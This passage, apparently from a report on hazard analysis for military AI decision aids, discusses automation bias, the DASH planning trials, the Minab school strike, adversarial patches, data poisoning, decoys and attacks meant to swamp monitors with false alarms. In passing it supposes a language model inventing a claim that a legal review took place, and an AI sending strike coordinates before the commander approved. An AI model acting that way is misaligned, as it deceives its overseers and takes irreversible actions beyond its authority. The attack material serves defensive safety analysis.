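The barracks entry affects both the ranking and the sentence about civilian buildings, so the two seem to support each other. In *Technology and tactics*, Assaad and Williams (2026) imagine a similarly structured aid for leaders deciding whether to go to war. Its threat analysis goes both to the leader and to the models that propose strategies. If the analysis is wrong, the proposed strategies will tend to fit it, and the leader could mistake the match for confirmation. Assaad and Williams worry more about this kind of subtle influence, which is harder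 to trace, than about a leader declaring war because a machine recommends it.

### Omitted options and invented facts

A ranked list shows only the options the aid considered. If "wait for the next satellite pass" is not among them, the commander is less likely to think of it. Wood and colleagues mention the worry that decision aids may worsen *action bias*, a tendency to do something rather than nothing. They also mention framing effects, in which people choose differently depending on how someone presents the same facts. For example, "a 90% chance of destroying the launcher" may win approval more easily than "a one in ten chance of leaving it intact".

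A list of options can also look more varied than it is. The top three might all be missile attacks from the same ship at different times, and all three would rely on the same misidentification of a clinic as a barracks. Designers can require the aid to show different kinds of options and to always include holding fire and gathering more information.

Language models can also *hallucinate*, which means producing fluent output that is false or has no basis in the data. An invented sentence such as "the legal adviser has reviewed this target" would be especially harmful, because it reads like evidence that a safeguard worked. Designers can make the aid link every factual statement to a stored record. Software can then confirm that the record exists, but a person may still have to check whether it supports the statement. A language model that can operate other software could also exceed its authority,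 for example by sending the coordinates to the ship before the commander has approved the attack.

### Johnson's taxonomy of failures

In 2021 Bonnie Johnson and Scot Miller led a Naval Postgraduate School project on software that helps people decide whether to fire. Johnson and colleagues distinguish failure modes, the ways an aid fails its users, from root causes, and sort the failure modes into three groups.

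| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Poor recommendations | Predictions are biased, skewed or uncertain |
| Problems between people and the aid | Operators distrust it, rely on it too much, ignore it, misunderstand it or introduce errors |
| Attack | An adversary takes control of the aid, corrupts its outputs, jams it or reads its information |

The root causes that arise before deployment are mostly the data faults described earlier, along with wrong objectives and unsuitable algorithms. After deployment, the causes include errors in the data the aid receives, situations too complex for it, outputs nobody can explain, and operator mistakes.

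Separating failure modes from root causes is useful because the same failure can need different repairs. In the valley, the commander relied too much on the aid, and one root cause was a wrong record in an operational database, which retraining the recogniser would not correct. The taxonomy separates the two less clearly for trust, which it lists as both a failure mode and a root cause. It also has no entry for an option the aid left out, or for advice that arrives faster than people can check it, so analysts who use it as a checklist should add both.

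Johnson and colleagues sort remedies into four types:

- *Inherently safe design* reduces uncertainty at the source, for example by removing variables that do not cause the outcome. In the earlier missile example, this would mean stopping the recogniser from using concrete as a clue.
- *Safety reserves* are margins. For the most part, Johnson and colleagues mean more thorough validation of the training data and more time for training.
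- *Safe fail* keeps the system safe after something has gone wrong, through human override, manual operation or self-diagnosis.
- *Procedural safeguards* are measures during operations, such as audits, training, warnings and continuing evaluation.

Validating data is good practice, but it doesn't provide a reserve the way extra steel in a bridge does. A planner would come closer to having one if it kept every strike further from known civilian buildings than the weapon's expected effects require. Self-diagnosis has the same weakness as the monitors discussed earlier. Software that checked its own inputs would detect nothing abnormal in the clinic's record.

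Johnson and colleagues also propose that the system should act more automatically when people have less time to weigh the options. A ship under missile attack may well need this. But the human check then weakens when events move fastest, so a hazard analysis has to cover the most automated mode as well as the normal one.

### The 2021 study of battle-management aids

Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021), five students advised by Johnson and Miller, tried this kind of analysis on air and missile defence software in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*. They began with a model of a typical engagement that had four functions: sensing the threat, communicating, engaging, and assessing whether the interceptor had destroyed its target. They listed 30 safety concerns across these functions, then invented three scenarios and drew fault trees, diagrams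 that trace a mishap back to the failures that could cause it.

| Scenario | Central problem | Failure modes | Main proposed controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear-armed missile approaches the United States | The aid's advice conflicts with the crew's own plans | 13 | Time limits for decisions, regular updates to plans, training |
| A swarm of drones attacks a destroyer | The aid has seen only harmless swarms | 9 | Better programming, monthly data updates, backups |
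| Bombers and cruise missiles threaten an airfield | A strategic aid and a local one disagree | 7 | Programming that lets the aids work together |

In the airfield scenario, the strategic aid recommends attacking the bombers, while the local aid recommends stopping the cruise missiles they have already launched. Even if each recommendation is right for its own objective, the base may be hit while people decide which to follow, because nobody set the priority in advance.

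Cruz and colleagues classed 19 of the 29 failure modes as operational, 15 as programming errors, eight as problems between people and machines, and two as adversarial attacks, with some in more than one class. All 29 involved the "communicate" function, which includes working out and choosing a course of action. This supports the idea that decisions need as much analysis as sensors and launchers, but the evidence is weaker than it appears because the students chose scenarios about conflicting or mistaken advice.

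The ratings are the weakest part. The students rated likelihood and impact on five-step scales, using a federal framework meant mainly for information security and privacy. They acknowledge that they could not quantify the risks of hypothetical systems. Some of their judgements also conflict. They call the likelihood of biased advice in the airfield scenario low, but then rate "bias and focus drift" as medium-high. They rate the impact of user error as minor "because the AI will be making the recommendations", but if users are supposed to catch bad recommendations, their errors could be as serious as the aid's.

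Several proposed controls need more work before a programme could use them. "Programming" is a remedy for 17 of the 29 failure modes, which gives a developer little to build or test. Monthly data updates would not have saved the destroyer, because every earlier swarm had been harmless and newer data would still have trained the aid to treat swarms as harmless. A written rule that alerts the crew to any unidentified swarm within a set distance would be more dependable.

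For slow decisions, the students suggest that the aid should recalculate after a time limit. This deals with stale advice, but the plan on the screen might change just as an officer presses "approve". The aid would need to freeze the plan during review or request approval again after a change. The study is most useful as a set of prompts for analysts, who should make their own ratings.

### The Air Force's planning trials

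In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams had about two weeks to build tools that propose courses of action, such as which aircraft and weapons to use against a set of targets.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports figures for the second trial from Major General Robert Claude, who helped to run the programme. Human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, which is about 400 times the human rate. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, which reports remarks by the same general, gives 10 seconds for one machine plan and 16 minutes for one human plan, which is 96 times the human rate.

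Some of its plans would not have worked. The general said that the errors were subtle, such as not using the right kind of sensor for the weather. An officer could easily approve such a plan because its targets, aircraft and timings all look sensible. The crew might then be unable to identify the target through cloud, and have to either turn back or guess. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that the tools could also propose nonsensical options, which are less dangerous because people notice them.

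An official account, Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, is more favourable. It describes the software as on par with the human teams in accuracy. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and the account claims one change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

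That is 300 solutions for each problem. If an officer needed two minutes to check one, checking 300 would take ten hours and checking 6,000 would take 200 hours. If 70% were valid, about 90 of the 300 would be faulty. In practice the officer would look at a few near the top. If the ranking were unrelated to validity, the chance that the first five were all valid would be 17% (0.7⁵). More options help a commander only if the software can filter out the bad ones or people have time to.

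The third trial produced the best results. The Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), describes seven software teams working with American, Canadian and British operators. The software produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

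Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One junior participant had no experience of electronic warfare, and the operators worked with unclassified approximations of the data they normally use. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, but the company with the best tool had first reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software. Part of the 97% may be due to that preparation, which a headquarters might not have time to repeat in a fast-moving war.

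The comparison is also between the best of several tools and typical human performance. Choosing the best tool after the test makes software look better than a buyer should expect from an average product. The Air Force account gives no average for all the tools.

The simulation also could not fully include weather, so people manually announced effects such as airfield closures. The result therefore provides little evidence that developers have fixed the kind of sensor error seen in the second trial. Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations. This is encouraging, but the account does not give the number of outputs the team examined, and the team could count only the hallucinations it noticed.

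A success rate of 97% would still leave about three bad plans in every 100. A plan could also be viable without being safe, and the published results include no separate figure for plans that would have endangered civilians or friendly forces. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

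### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice in place of one's own judgement or other evidence. People may follow a wrong recommendation, or fail to look for a problem because the machine has not given an alert. Cruz and colleagues give the example of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down a civilian airliner during a fight with small boats in the Persian Gulf. They quote an analysis that attributes the shootdown to overconfidence in the ship's combat system and a poor interface.

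Accidents like this show that over-reliance can kill, but not how common it is. The published DASH figures do not measure it either, because they compare the software's plans with people's plans, while automation bias concerns what people do after seeing the software's plan. Henley reports that the operators' trust grew steadily as they used the tools. One lieutenant said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. Greater trust is good only if operators still find the faults in such outputs.

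An experiment on automation bias has to include wrong advice on purpose. Suppose officers judge 20 cases, first without an aid, and get 20% of them wrong, which is four errors. A similar group judges the same cases with an aid that is right on 16 and wrong on four. With right advice these officers err 5% of the time, and with wrong advice 50%:

16 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.50 = 2.8 errors

The aid reduced the total number of errors from 4 to 2.8, but it raised the officers' error rate from 20% to 50% on the four cases where its advice was wrong. If those four include the hospital, the aid may have made the mission more dangerous even though average performance improved. A programme needs to report error rates separately for cases where the aid's advice is right and cases where it is wrong.

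War games offer another way to study how advice affects decisions. Assaad and Williams cite a 2020 game on deterrence by Wong and colleagues, in which AI-enabled systems were poor at interpreting human signals meant to deter, which made escalation more likely. The game predates the use of current language models in military planning, so its result may not apply to them. A game played entirely by language models would be more artificial still, because the models would respond to a written scenario with no lives at stake. Small changes in the wording might also alter the outcome. Such a game can show that a model sometimes recommends escalation, but not how often a commander would accept the recommendation.

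### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites UN and Iranian officials as saying that the strike killed at least 168 people, including over 100 children under 12. The strike is the clearest recent case of investigators examining the use of a decision aid, but much of the evidence is second-hand.

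US forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to Military Times, it combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, recommends weapons, and uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If 50 teams had shared the work equally and taken no breaks, each would have had about 72 minutes per target. The actual number of teams and the time they spent are not public.

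The Pentagon has not released its inquiry. Most of what is known about it comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg, as reported in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. By their account, the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, but walls, separate entrances and a playground had since appeared. An intelligence analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility.

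The officials also described why staff might have missed the mistake. An order for an overwhelming opening attack left less time to finalise targets, and the military had cut its civilian-protection staff. Some personnel at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

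A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a separate strike on Lamerd. Its report is not binding, and the finding as reported concerns the attacks, not Maven. According to The New Indian Express, the available reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school by itself.

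Former military officials had said in March that humans were to blame, not AI, because people had supplied the old data. This is compatible with the later account, since Maven could have worked as designed while its users relied on a check that it did not perform. In Johnson's terms, the root cause was an error in operational data and the failure mode was over-reliance. If the leaked account is right, two simple controls would have been valuable: a written list of what the software does not check, and a display of the date when someone last confirmed each target's use.

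More than 120 members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether it had used artificial intelligence to identify the school as a target. Wood and colleagues' argument for precision applies here, because a "yes" could mean that a recogniser had labelled the building, that a ranking program had moved it up a list, or that a language model had summarised an old record. Investigators would learn more by asking which component first produced the coordinates, which record it used, and who was supposed to confirm that record.

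According to a source quoted by Bloomberg, Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These tools may prevent some mistakes, but they could also encourage the same habit. Suppose ten records in 1,000 are dangerously out of date and the new tool flags nine. If staff stop checking unflagged records, nobody will find the tenth.

### Does a human decision-maker make the software less critical?

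The American standard MIL-STD-882E gives software that only informs a decision a lower control category than software that acts alone, and a lower category usually means less safety work. There is a sound reason for this, since a person can use information the aid lacks, ask for another photograph or refuse to attack. In the valley, a phone call to someone who knew the area could have saved the clinic. After the second DASH trial, Major General Claude said that people would have to check the plans and make the decisions for the foreseeable future.

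Over-reliance limits how much credit this deserves. Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations a day, three of them dangerous, and a person catches a fraction *c* of the dangerous ones. The expected number that get through is

3 × (1 − c)

One error gets through about every three days when *c* is 0.9, and nearly three get through every day when *c* is 0.1, although the person's signature looks almost the same in both cases. The value of *c* depends on whether the person has independent information, enough time and real freedom to refuse.

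A reviewer should treat the human check on an aid's recommendations like any other control measure and ask for evidence that it works. The programme could insert known bad recommendations into exercises, at the pace expected in war, and count how many the crews reject. Until it has results, the cautious assumption is that people will carry out most of the aid's recommendations. The exercise should also record how often crews reject good advice, since a crew that wrongly ignores a warning of an incoming missile may die. The programme should plant errors only in exercises, because an error that a crew missed in live operations could lead to a real strike.

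## Deception, tampering and changed conditions

Most safety engineering deals with hazards that nobody causes on purpose, such as ice forming on a missile's camera window. An enemy, however, looks for conditions in which the recogniser fails and then tries to create them, so a fault that appeared once in 1,000 tests could appear in every engagement once the enemy has found it. Every missile with the same software has the same fault. Berzins and colleagues expect hostile action to be far more likely in active conflict than in peacetime, so the threat also varies with time.

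Conditions also change without any hostile intent. After training ends, a component stays the same while the vehicles, sensors and orders around it change.

### Four kinds of hostile interference

| Interference | What the enemy alters | When | What the system may then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | The look of a real object, using a pattern designed to cause a wrong output | During use | Miss a launcher, or output "launcher" for a bus |
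| Decoy | The scene, by adding an imitation target | During use | Attack the imitation and whatever is near it |
| Data poisoning | Training images or their labels | Before training or retraining | Pass its tests, then fail on inputs the enemy chose |
| Supply-chain tampering | The finished model, other software or hardware | During development, delivery or repair | Stop working, or give wrong outputs in certain conditions |

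An adversarial pattern exploits the way a component processes images, so a person may still see an ordinary bus with odd markings. A good decoy looks like a launcher to people too, so a crew's check of the picture is a weaker safeguard against it. If the enemy puts an inflatable launcher in a hospital car park, the missile could kill patients, and those deaths would count as a mishap even though the recogniser gave the output anyone would expect from the image.

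Poisoned data is hard to find by testing if the test images come from the same source and have the same false labels. Kroll and Berzins note that people can often tell when someone has released stolen data, but tampering leaves little evidence, and its extent is largely unknown. A digital signature can show that a file has not changed since someone signed it, but not that the labels were right at the time. A programme therefore also needs records of where the data came from and a test set from another source.

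Tampering can occur at many points in the supply chain. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) mentions compromised hardware and commercial products as well as poisoned data sets. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that an attacker with access to the computers will often find it more practical to attack the software than to craft adversarial inputs. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) says that testers should try such attacks but cannot cover every possible weakness. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days to produce a policy on these threats, including model tampering and supply-chain attacks.

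Kroll and Berzins warn that an enemy who learns how a model works can use that knowledge to design adversarial inputs. If a missile lands without exploding, its owners should therefore assume that the enemy may soon have a copy of its recogniser.

An enemy can also target the monitors described earlier. The Department of Defense warns of junk data meant to influence a system's outputs, and of inputs meant to make monitoring more expensive. An enemy who can trigger a monitor for unfamiliar inputs at will could exhaust the operators with false alarms or make every missile abort.

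### Do laboratory attacks work outdoors?

An adversarial pattern that works on a stored image may fail once someone has printed it, fixed it to a vehicle and photographed it from the air. *AdvScene* (2026) describes changes in viewpoint, light, distance, printing and sensor noise as a central challenge for such attacks.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) tested printed patterns on and around cars, filmed from about 40 metres up and from a drone at about 60 metres. Woo and Lee had full knowledge of the detector, which an enemy might lack. The detector's average confidence that a vehicle was present fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal level. The attack succeeds at the low end of that range but probably fails at the high end. For example, if the normal confidence is 90% and the software reports anything above 50%, a fall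 to 20% of normal gives 18% and hides the car, while a fall to 75% gives about 68% and leaves it on the display.

Simulation poorly predicted which pattern would work best outdoors. On stored images, strips around the car reduced confidence by up to 86%, compared with 73% for a pattern on the roof, but the roof pattern was generally more effective outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that the roof pattern stays aligned with the car, whereas small errors in placing the strips make them less effective.

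On the stored images, the detector's average precision (a score out of 100 that falls with missed vehicles and false detections) was 56 with no pattern, 20 with a random pattern on the roof and 6 with the designed one. By this measure, most of the drop came from covering the roof with something unusual, although Woo and Lee attribute it mainly to the design. Simulated weather alone lowered the score from 56 to 34. An analyst should therefore consider tarpaulins and fog as well as designed patterns. The outdoor filming took place in sun and shade, so it provides no evidence about real rain or fog.

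Printed patterns meant to fool a detector sometimes work less well from further away. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) photographed patterns meant to hide people, and the detector's average precision rose from about 60 at close range to 85 at nine metres. Woo and Lee's patterns worked from much further away, probably because they were large enough to cover much of a car roof. A pattern's size in the image is likely to matter more than its distance from the camera.

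Complete products can also behave differently from the components that researchers usually attack. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial systems that read road signs. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions, but overall success was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that many of these systems store a sign's location once they detect it, so an attack must hide the sign in every image. If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding a sign in each image, and the images are independent, it has only a 12% chance of hiding the sign in all of 20 images (0.9²⁰). However, the same memory makes it easier to create a false sign. A pattern with a 10% chance of doing so in each image has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20, and the system may then store the false sign. A missile that keeps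 tracking whatever it once labelled "launcher" would have the same weakness.

There is less evidence from military settings. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined attacks meant to hide objects and found many infeasible in practice because the attacker would need too much knowledge or an impractical way of delivering the attack. Older methods of deception can be more practical and effective. A camouflage net, for example, works without knowledge of the enemy's software.

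DARPA likewise writes that nobody has demonstrated the "theoretical" attacks in operational settings, but it describes the security risks to battlefield systems as largely unknown. The manager of its SABER programme, which is building a team to attack military AI in tests, told DARPA that no well-developed capability existed for assessing systems already in use. The lack of demonstrated attacks is therefore weak reassurance, since few people have been equipped to look for them. The manager was particularly concerned about enemies who combine several kinds of attack.

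### Have defences improved since 2021?

In 2021 Berzins and colleagues concluded that no published defence against adversarial inputs was viable. They noted that one software toolbox contained 50 ways of generating such inputs. Their own project had developed a defence that outperformed earlier ones, but they did not consider the problem solved. At the end of 2022 Kroll and Berzins still wrote that all known defences had been shown to fail.

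In a more recent comparison, Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defences against 13 methods of making adversarial patterns, mostly patterns that hide people. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision was 31. The best defence raised it to 77. But an enemy can choose the attack that works best, so the lowest score matters more than the average. The best defence scored 56 in its worst case, while another that averaged 57 fell to 6.

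Most of those results are for patterns that were not designed to defeat the defence. Zheng and colleagues tried attacks that took the defence into account and found that these could "substantially bypass existing defenses", although some defences held up fairly well. One of the more robust took about 30 seconds per image, long enough for the missile in the earlier example to fly 7.5 kilometres. In outdoor tests it also wrongly identified people as adversarial patterns.

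Some defences are mathematically proven to work, but only if the patterns stay within an assumed number and size, and an enemy could use more or larger ones.

The 2021 verdict is now too sweeping for attacks that the defenders have anticipated, but it still seems fair for attacks by an enemy who can study the defence and adapt. A programme should therefore avoid relying on a single camera, even a defended one. RAND recommends combining data from different kinds of sensor, which would help because a printed pattern that deceives a camera may have no effect on radar. But a good decoy may have a heater and metal reflectors as well as the right shape, so it could deceive several kinds of sensor at once.

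### Change without an attacker

The simplest changes affect the component's inputs. An enemy may introduce a new launcher, or a force may move to a region with different buildings. Maintenance staff may replace a camera with a newer model that meets the same purchasing specification but has sharper contrast. They could reasonably record this as a like-for-like repair, and nobody would retest the recogniser because its software had not changed. In the 2021 Air Force test, accuracy fell after the sensor and viewing angle changed, which is a reason to include the sensor model in the approved configuration and retest whenever it changes.

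Other changes alter the right response to the same images. Suppose an army that uses the same launcher as the enemy joins the war on the side firing the missile. The recogniser still correctly outputs "launcher" and the unfamiliar-input monitor detects nothing unusual, but the missile may now attack an ally. Only something outside the recogniser, such as a map of friendly positions, can prevent this.

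Revised rules of engagement have a similar effect. Suppose a force increases the minimum distance between a strike and a hospital from 100 to 500 metres. If the planning software checks this distance against a written limit, staff can change one number and test the result. If engineers trained the software on past plans that commanders approved, the old limit is implicit in thousands of examples. The software will keep recommending strikes 200 metres from hospitals until someone retrains it or adds a separate check. Berzins and colleagues left open how forces should review doctrine and procedures for hazards of this kind. A practical first step would be to give the people who issue new rules a list of the learned components that depend on the old ones.

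A system's own success can also change its conditions. Suppose an enemy has 80 launchers in the open and 20 under nets, and the recogniser finds 90% of those in the open but only 30% of those under nets. It finds 78 of the 100, and the force destroys them. Eight launchers in the open and 14 under nets remain. At the same rates, the recogniser will find about 52% of the survivors:

(8 × 0.9 + 14 × 0.3) / 22 = 52%

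If engineers then retrain it on pictures of the 78 destroyed launchers, only 8% of those pictures will show nets, although 64% of the remaining launchers are under nets.

Kroll and Berzins note that engineers can handle seasonal change by including the time of year in the input. Sudden events are harder to handle, especially in military use, where the enemy benefits from surprise.

### Why a decline can go unnoticed

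Analysts can seldom confirm what was at a site, partly because strikes destroy evidence and the site may be in enemy territory. A launcher that the recogniser missed goes unrecorded unless it later fires or another sensor finds it. Since analysts mostly inspect what the system flagged, they learn more about its false alarms than about its misses.

Analysts may learn the correct answers for too few of a recogniser's outputs to detect a decline in its accuracy. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 85% and analysts can check 20 outputs. On average they will find three errors instead of one, but there is an 18% chance that they will find at most one and miss the decline. If they could check 100 outputs, they would expect five errors at 95% accuracy, and the chance of finding five or fewer after the decline would be well below 1%.

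A force can also watch for indirect signs of deterioration, such as a change in how often the recogniser outputs "launcher" or how often crews overrule it. These signs are available immediately, but they are ambiguous. Twice as many launchers on the display could mean that the recogniser has got worse or that the enemy has brought up more launchers. Crews may also overrule it less often because they have stopped checking its output. Some independent checks are therefore worth the expense, such as sending a drone to photograph a random sample of the objects that the recogniser labelled as harmless.

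The Department of Defense says in its 2025 guide that performance monitoring is of the "utmost importance", but officials may accept the risk of not monitoring a system if they document their reasons. For a weapon, they should also document how anyone would learn that the recogniser had become unreliable.

### How an update can create a hazard

Retraining is the obvious response to a decline, but it can introduce new errors because it changes the parameters that produce all the component's outputs. Suppose the old version is wrong on 50 of 1,000 test images. The new version corrects 35 of those errors but makes 25 new ones, so it is wrong on 40. Accuracy has risen from 95% to 96%, but the new errors could include every hospital with a helicopter pad. A reviewer should ask for a list of the images that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

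The surrounding system may also depend on the old version's behaviour. If the new version gives higher confidence scores, an unchanged engagement threshold of 0.99 will let more wrong targets through, even if the software ranks objects in the same order. Crews who learned to distrust the old version in dust may not know that the new one is worse in snow. During a gradual rollout, two ships may receive different advice about the same object.

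Some components continue to learn during use. Kroll and Berzins warn that these can get worse at handling rare cases, or cases they last encountered many updates ago, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Limiting how much new data can change important parameters reduces the problem. Learning in the field also lets an enemy influence the training data by choosing what the sensors observe. The Department of Defense treats when to stop learning as an operational risk decision and notes that the choice affects how an enemy could attack.

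Keeping the earlier version ready is a sensible precaution, but reverting to it brings back the fault the update was meant to fix. Crews therefore need to know which conditions are unsafe for each version.

### Withholding updates or hurrying them

In *Using Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Safety* (2021), Miller and Nagy advised the Navy to withhold new training data from systems in the field because nobody yet understood the process well enough. They wanted NOSSA, the Navy's weapon safety authority, to re-examine every update. They admitted that this was "not a long term solution", and noted that the Navy was working to deliver ordinary software patches to the fleet in hours. But training sets are large, so sending them by radio is difficult and unreliable. They also recommended that NOSSA's evaluators keep reviewing fielded systems' performance frequently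 after approving them.

In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, argues for "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt" and for deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. The case for speed is serious, because if an enemy changes its camouflage every month and a review takes six months, every approved version will be out of date when it arrives.

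The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the 30-day target applies to general-purpose models from commercial suppliers, which are more likely to be used for drafting briefings than for guiding missiles. Staff at a headquarters can run the old and new versions of a planner side by side and return to the old one within minutes. A faulty update to a missile in a ship's magazine may go unnoticed until someone fires the missile. But a planner can affect hundreds of targets in a day, and replacing its language model could change all its recommendations. Under the 2025 guide, adding a model to an approved system typically requires a cybersecurity assessment but no new authorisation of the whole system. A programme should not count that assessment as a safety test, since a model that nobody has tampered with can still recommend attacking a clinic.

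A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose the current version makes two dangerous errors a week. A sound update would reduce this to 0.5, but there is a 10% chance that the update has a hidden fault that causes 20 errors a week. Two weeks of tests would reveal the fault. The expected number of errors during those two weeks is

release now: 2 × (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 20) = 4.9

test first: 2 × 2 = 4

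Testing first is slightly better. But if new camouflage has raised the current version's errors to 10 a week, testing first would lead to 20 errors, and releasing the update immediately would be much better. The choice depends heavily on how badly the current version is performing, which a force at war may be unable to measure.

The force can also stop using the recogniser in the affected area and attack only coordinates that people have confirmed. This avoids the old errors and the untested update, but means missing some targets. It is probably the best default for a weapon when nobody knows the current error rate. But for a ship's missile defence, switching off the component could be more dangerous than using either version.

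Preparation can shorten the delay. The Department of Defense advises programmes to define the conditions for retraining before they field a model. Programmes could also agree in advance who approves an urgent update and keep a permanent set of test images that includes hospitals, friendly vehicles and past failures. If that preparation cuts the tests from two weeks to two days, waiting for the results would lead to about three errors in the camouflage example instead of 20, which is also fewer than using the untested update for two weeks would cause.

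## Methods for finding the hazards of a particular system

An analyst who knows how learned components fail in general must still work out which failures could hurt someone in a particular system. Safety engineers have several methods for this, and they can try them all on a fictional test case that Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) developed with NOSSA funding and describe in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*. In this case, a mission planner sends two robots to deliver dangerous, valuable packages to one person. Delivery to anyone else is a catastrophic mishap.

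### The package-delivery case

Two pickup trucks carry the robots part of the way. The robots then walk, following satellite-navigation waypoints that the planner produced beforehand. At a certain distance from the recipient, a switching function transfers navigation to a learned component that looks for the recipient through a colour and infrared camera. The robots may take different routes but must arrive together, because the recipient will not wait for a second package and the late robot might give its package to someone else. The streets contain traffic, other robots, thieves and people who look like the recipient from the side.

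| Part | What it does | Type of software |
|---|---|---|
| Selector (planner) | Picks one of five kinds of "meta-model", a table of simulation statistics for part of a route | Naïve Bayes classifier with 17 inputs |
| Estimator (planner) | Fills gaps in those tables | Random forest, which combines many decision trees |
| Optimiser (planner) | Pairs robots with routes | Conventional search |
| Recogniser (robot) | Identifies the recipient and steers the last stretch | Neural network trained mostly on synthetic images |
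| Timing function (robot) | Adjusts speed and direction so that both robots arrive together | Neural network trained with a reward |
| Motion controller (robot) | Walks, secures the package and holds it out | Neural network |

The simultaneous arrival and the use of the word "seeker" for the recogniser suggest a disguised pair of guided weapons. Nagy and Sivapragasam modelled the technology on real naval research, so it is more realistic than the story. They had finished only the design analysis and were still building the software, so they had no test results from the complete system. The design is also inconsistent, because the recogniser uses the recipient's side profile in one passage and the face in another, which would require different training images.

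### Functional hazard analysis

In functional hazard analysis, analysts list what the system must do and ask what would happen if each function were absent, wrong, early or late. They follow each effect through the system until it hurts someone or something stops it. Part of an analysis of the robots might look like this:

| Function | Absent | Wrong | Early or late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan routes | The robots stay on the trucks | A route leads to the wrong street | Late: the recipient has gone |
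| Switch to the recogniser | The robot walks to its last waypoint without looking for anyone | The robot starts searching outside the wrong building | Early: it searches among more people |
| Recognise the recipient | The robot keeps its package | A lookalike receives the package | Late: the robot walks past the recipient |
| Synchronise arrival | One robot arrives after the recipient has left | Both robots aim for the wrong time | Late: one robot has to hurry through traffic |
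| Hold out the package | The recipient cannot take it | The robot drops it | Early: a passer-by can take it |

Suppose jamming shifts the robot's estimated position, so that the switch happens 200 metres from the recipient instead of 100. The recogniser then searches four times the area and may have to reject 200 people instead of 50. If it has a 0.1% chance of mistaking each of them for the recipient, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake rises from about 5% to 18%. After a mistake, the motion controller slows the robot, unsecures the package and holds it out to the wrong person.

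The cause of this hazard is in the conventional part of the navigation system, so analysts who examined only the learned components could miss it. Nagy and Miller studied human-machine teamwork in the same case, and none of the 15 numbered rows in their published table covers the switch.

Nagy and Sivapragasam found no gaps in using functional hazard analysis to identify safety-significant functions. They reason that the severity of a mishap and the amount of control a function has do not depend on how engineers built the function. For example, giving a package to a stranger is equally bad whether a neural network or a written rule chose the recipient.

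### Which functions need special treatment?

How engineers built a function does matter when analysts decide how to examine it. The most critical software needs analysis of its code, which Nagy and Sivapragasam consider probably impossible for a learned function. They therefore propose a test for functions that need special treatment, which they call "AI Type". A function scores one point for each of these statements that is true:

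- Its developers used approximations, such as simulations or synthetic data, in place of an equation that accurately describes the physics.
- Its developers used a sample of the cases it could meet, and the full population is larger.

For the first statement, analysts can ask whether another developer could have produced different statistics under the same conditions. For the second, they can compare the size of the training set with that of the whole population. If developers already had every possible case, they could write a conventional program instead of training a model.

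The recogniser scores two because its training images are mostly synthetic and cannot cover every view of every passer-by. The planner's selector also scores two. Even if each of its 17 inputs had only two possible values, there would be 2¹⁷ = 131,072 combinations, and the project's 15,000 training samples could cover at most 11% of them.

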